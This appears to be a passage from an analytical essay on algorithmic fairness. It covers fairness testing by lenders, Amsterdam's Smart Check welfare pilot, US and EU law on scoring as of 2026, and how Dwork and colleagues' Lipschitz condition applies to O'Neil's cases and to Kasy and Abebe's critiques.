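Lenders' fear of legal liability for disparate treatment hinders better methods. Many lenders won't let the people who build models see data on race, or even the results of the fairness tests, so in effect they practise awareness only when they test a model. One engineer said that modellers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong. Another institution gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, in case they used it to work out applicants' race.

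Executives can overrule the fairness team and reject a fairer model because it costs too much, as long as they accept the legal risk. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend the result as common practice. An engineer who had also been a regulator said many institutions mainly wanted "a credible performance" of the search for fairer models.

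Fairness teams did get some models changed, so the interviews don't quite support the conclusion that the programmes are for show. Participants saw much less of this work at companies the law didn't cover, and one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Regulators made the difference, and participants worried about visits from bank examiners more than about lawsuits. Examiners can ask for the test results without a customer complaint.

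The study has no figures on how much any of this reduced discrimination. It also left out small lenders and state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' work too favorably. In Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, one of the researchers says nobody knows what lending would have looked like without the examinations, though she suspects it could have been far worse.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

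Amsterdam tried from the start to build a fair score to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for mistakes or fraud. City officials had in mind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

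The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and whether they had received benefits before. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The designers chose a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised someone's score. They hired outside consultants, tested for several kinds of bias and asked welfare recipients for their views.

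The first version was still biased. Among people whose applications were sound, it flagged those from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The team responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count for more. Suppose earlier investigations had found problems with 30% of foreign applicants and 20% of Dutch ones. The team could weight the cases until both rates were 25%, so that a detail that was only correlated with nationality would no longer predict a problem. In tests on past data, reweighting largely removed the bias.

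In 2023 Amsterdam tried Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications over three months. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and it flagged more people than they did, although the city had hoped for fewer investigations. The city dropped it that November.

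Past investigations are a poor guide to new applicants, because caseworkers chose many of the people investigated. Chance may also have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of each sex in the long run, a pilot of this size would often show a gap between the sexes of 1.5 percentage points and occasionally one of 3. Chance can also make a biased model look fair, so three months is a short time for deciding whether to approve a model.

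The Amsterdam trial shows that passing fairness tests on old data is weak evidence about how a score will treat new people. Some people also take it as proof that fair scoring is impossible, but that goes too far, since only one model with 15 characteristics failed in one city. Amsterdam ran the score alongside the staff it might replace, as O'Neil recommends, and the trial worked in the sense that the city found the faults before they affected thousands of people.

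### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act would require checks of this kind for credit, hiring and welfare scores, which it treats as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight, and public bodies and lenders that use them will have to assess the effects on people's rights. An amendment postponed these duties shortly before they were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, so most of the scores O'Neil writes about fall under the earlier one. Until then, Europeans rely mainly on data protection law, including the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments.

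American federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allows. The CFPB told its staff not to pursue lenders on statistical evidence alone, and in November it proposed a rule removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Black and colleagues note that the rule was final by June 2026.

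Disparate treatment remains illegal, and borrowers may still be able to sue over disparate impact, because the CFPB's rule does not settle what the Act means and courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. For mortgages, the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But examiners have stopped asking lenders for the results of model tests, and the interviews suggest that lenders run those tests because examiners ask for the results. A lender that worries only about disparate treatment has a strong reason to return to fairness through blindness.

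Employment law is under similar pressure. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memo that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in hiring conflict with the statute behind them. In September, Mills adds, the attorneys general of 14 states replied that they would keep enforcing the doctrine. States that write new AI rules also face challenges. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its broad law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. A judge suspended enforcement in April 2026, and Colorado has since passed a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green.

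The most direct audit law has been in force in New York City since July 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by race and sex every year, and must publish the results. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. Mills reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines.

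### Auditing power as well as scores

All these audits begin after an institution has decided what to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu, who criticised the health care score on this ground, want every important audit to include a "power test" with four questions. Who defined the problem, and what would happen without the system? Who controls the data and the model? Who benefits, and who bears the errors? Who can contest a decision?

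Houston's teacher scores would have done badly on the question of control, because the district could not check the work of the company it paid. The question about benefits and errors is especially useful for welfare systems, because a city may save money by making applicants spend more time proving their honesty, and error rates don't include that time.

Ragnedda and Ruiu respond to the objection that auditors have no business making public policy. They agree that auditors shouldn't replace legislators or courts, but argue that the choice of target is already a policy decision, and that treating it as a technical detail only protects it from scrutiny. This is convincing as far as it goes. The harder problem is that there is no standard that an answer to their four questions must meet. A bank could answer them all in a well-written report and carry on as before, much as some lenders now document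 their disparities instead of reducing them.

Their proposal is stronger where it gives people a say before a system starts. Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose members include welfare recipients and their advocates, could have used it. The council objected to Smart Check in principle as well as to its errors, but it could only advise the city, and the pilot went ahead.

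## What the fairness condition would change in O'Neil's cases

The effect of the Lipschitz condition in O'Neil's cases depends on the metric. For prison scores and college advertising, changing the metric reverses the effect.

| Case | What the metric counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card offers | Repayment record | Forbids different offers to two visitors who differ only in neighbourhood |
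| Teacher dismissals | The teacher's score | Forbids firing one teacher and keeping another with nearly the same score, but accepts wrong scores |
| Prison risk scores | The prisoner's own crimes | Forbids counting relatives' records |
| Prison risk scores | Everything that predicts reoffending | Allows counting relatives' records |
| For-profit college advertising | Income | Allows aiming at the poor |
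| For-profit college advertising | School record | Forbids aiming at the poor, but allows a bad offer to everyone |

### Card offers and teachers

Two people with identical repayment records visit a credit card company's website, one from East Oakland and the other from a wealthy part of San Francisco. The metric puts them at distance 0, so both must have the same chance of seeing each card. An e-score that relies on location would break the condition.

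The company can't see those records because the marketing rule denies it access to credit scores. If it knows only visitors' locations, and any two neighbourhoods have residents with matching records, it can comply only by treating all neighbourhoods alike. Dwork and colleagues credit the computer scientist Boaz Barak with the observation that one can test a rule's fairness using data that was unavailable to the rule. A regulator with access to credit files could therefore test the offers without showing the company anyone's file. O'Neil describes another kind of test, in which Princeton researchers use software robots that pose online as rich or poor people and record how websites treat them.

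For the teachers, suppose a regulator sets the distance between two teachers at 0.02 for each point of difference in their scores on a 100-point scale, up to a maximum of 1, and a district fires everyone below 30. This breaks the condition because teachers with scores of 29 and 31 are only 0.04 apart, but one is certain to lose her job and the other is certain to keep it. Putting teachers near the line on probation wouldn't help, because that would create a sharp line on either side of probation. The district would have to draw lots or stop dismissing people by score.

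The fairness condition does not test whether the scores are accurate. O'Neil describes Tim Clifford, a New York teacher who scored 6 one year and 96 the next. In the first year he taught many special education pupils, whose results are hard to raise, and many top pupils, who had little room to improve. Under a metric that compares teachers by their scores, 6 and 96 are far apart, so a district could fire Clifford after the first year and reward him after the second without violating the condition.

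O'Neil also cites an analysis by Gary Rubinstein, a teacher and blogger, which found that one in four New York teachers had their scores change by 40 points between years while teaching the same subject. She concludes that the scores are practically random. If they were random and spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 36% of teachers would see a change that large. The scores therefore seem to contain some information, but not enough to justify firing anyone based on a single year's result. A metric based on actual teaching quality would expose the problem, but a district that could measure that quality wouldn't need the score.

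### Relatives' records

In the earlier example of a prison questionnaire, two men had the same criminal record but different scores, partly because one had a brother in prison. If the metric counts only a man's own crimes, the distance between them is 0 and they must have the same chance of a high-risk label, as O'Neil would want.

But Dwork and colleagues would prefer an accurate metric. If the task is to predict reoffending, and men with relatives in prison do reoffend more often, an accurate metric would rate the two men as different, and the fairness condition would allow their scores to differ. O'Neil is willing to give up some accuracy by throwing out the data about whom a prisoner knows, along with his job and credit rating.

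The mathematics works equally well with either metric, so the condition can't settle this disagreement. But it fits one of her distinctions well, because each metric belongs to a particular task. A regulator could ignore relatives' records when a judge in Idaho uses the questionnaire for sentencing, and count them when Rhode Island uses it to choose prisoners for a programme that might help them.

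### For-profit colleges

For-profit colleges are companies that sell degrees, mostly to students who pay with federal loans. O'Neil writes that their enrolment tripled between 2004 and 2014, to 11% of American students.

By O'Neil's account, these colleges looked for customers in the poorest postcodes, especially among people who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. They ran many advertisements at once and kept the ones that brought in the most students per dollar. They also bought names from "lead generators", one of which collected phone numbers by posting fake job listings. A promising name could cost $150. Recruiters then called, and one person received more than 180 calls in a month.

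Corinthian, one of the largest of these companies, spent $120 million a year on marketing and pursued 2.4 million leads, of whom 60,000 enrolled. These students brought in $600 million in annual revenue, or about $10,000 each, and cost about $2,000 each to recruit. One Corinthian division charged $68,800 for an online paralegal degree, while many traditional colleges charged less than $10,000 for such courses. In 2013 California's attorney general accused Corinthian of lying about how many graduates found jobs and of targeting "isolated" people with "low self esteem". The company went bankrupt in 2015, and its students still owed $3.5 billion.

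A federal rule helped make poor students profitable. It let a for-profit college get up to 90% of its funding from federal aid, so a student who raised $3,000 could bring in another $27,000 in government loans. O'Neil accepts that some students learned useful skills. But she reports that researchers sent employers nearly 9,000 invented résumés and found that a for-profit diploma was worth about as much as a high school one.

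Suppose the metric for such advertising counts income, and puts poor people at distance 0 from each other and 1 from rich people. The condition would then allow the college to show its advertisement to every poor person and no rich ones. In Dwork and colleagues' design, the trusted data owner would even help, since its job is to find the campaign that is best for the college among those the condition allows.

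Dwork and colleagues' introduction lists reverse redlining, which usually means aiming bad deals at poor or minority neighbourhoods, among the practices the condition prevents. The condition does prevent this targeting if the metric for comparing people ignores income and neighbourhood. If the metric counts only school records, a college advertising an overpriced course must give a poor woman and a rich woman with the same grades the same chance of seeing the advertisement. But the condition doesn't restrict what the college sells, so the college can comply by showing the advertisement to both. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 poor people who see it enrol, compared with 2 of every 1,000 rich people, whose families know that the course is overpriced. Most of the debt would still fall on the poor.

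### Judging people by others like them

O'Neil objects to e-scores because they judge a person by how similar people have behaved. "Fairness Through Awareness" also relies on similarity, but it requires that similar people be treated similarly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the condition checks a person's treatment against how similar people are treated and does not use their behaviour as evidence about that person.

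When the metric is based on Maria's own bill-paying, both sides can be satisfied. The condition compares her with people who have paid their bills as she has, wherever she lives. O'Neil also compares like with like when she criticises Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential who argued in 1896 that Black Americans were uninsurable as a race. Hoffman had put a Black schoolteacher in Boston in the same category as a sharecropper in the Mississippi Delta.

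O'Neil's critique and the fairness condition do conflict when the metric is based on a person's friendships. O'Neil describes a credit rating, patented by Facebook, based on people's social networks. It would probably work against a hardworking housecleaner in East St. Louis with unemployed friends. Suppose the metric puts her at a distance of 0.1 from friends who have a 10% chance of getting a loan. The condition would then limit her own chance to at most 20%, even if she has paid every bill on time, so the lender would have to judge her partly by her friends.

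If a metric is based on conduct, someone still has to decide which conduct is relevant. In 2009 American Express cut some customers' credit limits and told them that people who shopped at certain places were more likely to fall behind on payments. People choose where to shop, but few would call that choice a fair test of whether they pay their debts. The company later said it had looked only at broad spending patterns, not at particular shops.

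A score based only on relevant conduct also can't assess people who have no record of that conduct. O'Neil imagines a graduate who spends five years bringing clean water to African villages and comes home with no credit history. Facebook's rating would help him get a loan because his old classmates are bankers and software designers, but a metric based only on repayment would have no data on him.

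### What each approach makes public

Dwork and colleagues want the metric to be public, but the company can keep its decision rule and its reasons for preferring some customers secret. They aim to give the company "as much freedom as possible". O'Neil wants people to receive an alert whenever someone uses a credit score to judge them, see the data behind the score and be able to correct mistakes.

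A public metric would not help Maria much if the bank refused her. She could find out that she and another applicant were at distance 0, but not what chance either of them had of getting a loan. She could be refused even with a 90% chance, so a single refusal would not prove that the bank had violated the fairness condition. To check that, someone would have to inspect the rule or collect the results of many similar applicants.

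O'Neil uses the case of Duane Buck, whom a Texas jury convicted of murder in 1997, to show how openness can help. A psychologist testified that being black made a defendant more dangerous, and the jury sentenced Buck to death. The testimony was on the record, so the state's attorney general could later identify six other cases like it and order new hearings. A secret risk score leaves no such record. But openness achieved little here, since the six prisoners who got new hearings were sentenced to death again. And a prisoner who can read his entire file still can't tell whether the court treated similar prisoners better unless he can also make the comparison that the fairness condition requires.

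Choosing the legitimate factors in O'Neil's audit method is much like choosing a metric. The main difference is that a metric fixes the permitted difference in treatment in advance, whereas her audit uses the insurer's own figures, which overcharging can distort, to estimate how much difference a factor justifies.

The condition could also catch overcharging that doesn't follow racial lines. O'Neil cites a complaint by the Consumer Federation of America that the insurer Allstate divided customers into 100,000 segments and charged more to people who were unlikely to look for a cheaper policy. Prices ranged from 90% below the average rate to 800% above it. Allstate called the complaint inaccurate but conceded that "marketplace considerations" played a part in its prices. If the metric compares drivers only by their expected claims, the condition requires that two drivers with the same expected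 claims have the same chance of each price, even if one is less likely to shop around. An audit by race would reveal the overcharging only if one race paid more of the extra charges.

On the other hand, the audit is much easier to carry out. A regulator can accept or reject credit scores as a factor without deciding how many points are equivalent to a year of driving experience, a decision that a metric counting both would require.

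### Whether fairness between equals is enough

Dwork and colleagues call their work "decidedly 'local'". They take the term from the economist Catarina Calsamiglia, who calls college admissions and taxation local problems because each policymaker is responsible for fairness on only one issue. They also quote the economist H. Peyton Young, who wrote that no equivalent of the market's invisible hand turns just small-scale decisions into a just society. They therefore don't promise that inequality would fall if every institution met their condition.

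Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, see a serious defect in most definitions of fairness. These definitions accept any inequality justified by "merit", which means whatever serves the decision-maker, such as a worker's contribution to profit. They also consider only treatment within one system and ignore how unequal people were beforehand. A further objection, that comparing groups hides inequality within them, doesn't apply to the Lipschitz condition, which compares individuals.

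The paper's formal results concern predictive parity, which requires that the people selected from each group have the same average merit. But one of its examples also works for the Lipschitz condition. In this example, workers are either advantaged or disadvantaged and either productive or unproductive, and the four combinations are equally common. Advantaged workers start with an income of 1 and disadvantaged workers with 0, and a job adds 1. An employer hires every productive worker. As long as the government pays a subsidy for hiring disadvantaged workers, the employer also hires the unproductive ones among them.

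| Type of worker | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

If the metric counts only productivity, the subsidised hiring breaks the Lipschitz condition, because the employer hires one unproductive worker and rejects another. Ending the subsidy makes the hiring fair under this metric, but it raises the variance of incomes from about 0.19 to 0.5, and the whole loss falls on people who had the least to begin with.

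Kasy and Abebe looked for the same effect in defendants' COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under the actual scores and under two alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. The other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Reoffended, among those rated above 4 out of 10 (Black, white) | Average days in jail (Black, white) |
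|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67%, 55% | 49, 37 |
| Actual | 64%, 60% | 53, 29 |
| Perfect prediction | 100%, 100% | 66, 43 |

By the standard of predictive parity, each row is fairer than the one above it. Yet the racial gap in jail time is 12 days with the adjusted scores and about 23 with either of the other two sets of scores. Perfect prediction also makes jail terms much more unequal overall. The estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded details but different scores were otherwise comparable, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. Some people would not be troubled by the last row, since everyone with a high score in it went on to reoffend.

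Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, extends the criticism to Dwork and colleagues by name. He calls individual fairness a form of "horizontal equity", or equal treatment of equals, and says that it does not restrict how an institution treats dissimilar people. This is slightly too strong, because the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in treatment between any two people less than 1 apart. But it never requires an institution to do more for someone who is worse off. Kasy would instead judge a system by its effect on people's welfare and give more weight to gains for those who have less.

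*Fair inequality* (2024), a set of slides, points out that two fields of research treat predictable differences in opposite ways. Researchers who study equality of opportunity consider a difference unfair if a person's background predicts it. Those who study discrimination consider a difference fair if the data can predict it, and they are suspicious of the unexplained remainder. Late payments, which depend partly on where a borrower grew up, could therefore be evidence of injustice in the first field and a good reason to refuse a loan in the second.

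Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose a system's objective. Dwork and colleagues leave that to the company, so a for-profit college that met the condition would still recruit whoever was most profitable. O'Neil makes a similar complaint about search advertising. When someone looking for food stamps clicks on a go-between's advertisement, the search engine earns a fee, the go-between gets a name to sell to for-profit colleges, and both count the click as a success.

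To measure this kind of power, Kasy and Abebe infer from a system's decisions how much weight it implicitly gives each person's welfare. Suppose a place in a hospital programme costs $2,000 and is worth $4,000 to one patient and $5,000 to another. If the hospital admits only the first, it is acting as if a dollar of benefit to her is worth more than 50 cents (2,000 / 4,000) and a dollar of benefit to the other patient is worth less than 40 cents (2,000 / 5,000). It therefore implicitly values her welfare over 25% more highly than the other patient's.

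Dwork and colleagues can answer the point about merit, because their metric doesn't have to follow the company's idea of it. In one of Kasy's examples, a company's software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that they will have to care for children or elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the software is unbiased because it maximises profit. A regulator who left caring duties out of the metric could forbid those decisions, whatever the cost to the company. A regulator could also count workers' starting incomes as a relevant difference, which would make the subsidised hiring acceptable. But hiring only productive workers would satisfy that metric too, so the condition can allow policies that reduce inequality without requiring anyone to adopt them.

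Judging systems only by total welfare also has a weakness. If a bank has one loan to give and two applicants would benefit equally, the total is the same whoever gets it, even if the banker chose his golfing partner. Kasy agrees that bias is worth studying as one of the causes of inequality, but the rejected applicant could reasonably say the banker wronged her whether or not inequality increased. The Lipschitz condition supports her complaint because it requires similar applicants to be treated similarly.

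Other critics doubt that constraining an algorithm helps disadvantaged people much. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, argue that popular fairness constraints often make members of marginalised groups worse off and can even harm every group. The earlier lender with three applicants is a small example, since high costs led it to comply by making fewer loans. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. This is true of the colleges, where much of the harm came from recruiters' phone calls and the price of the course.

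The conflict is mildest when an institution already wants to reduce inequality. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers decision-makers whose objective is the same as the measure of inequality. New York's plan to match homeless families with services, which O'Neil worked on, came fairly close to this. A for-profit college has no such aim, so a regulator worried about its students' debts would need to restrict what it charges and promises them.
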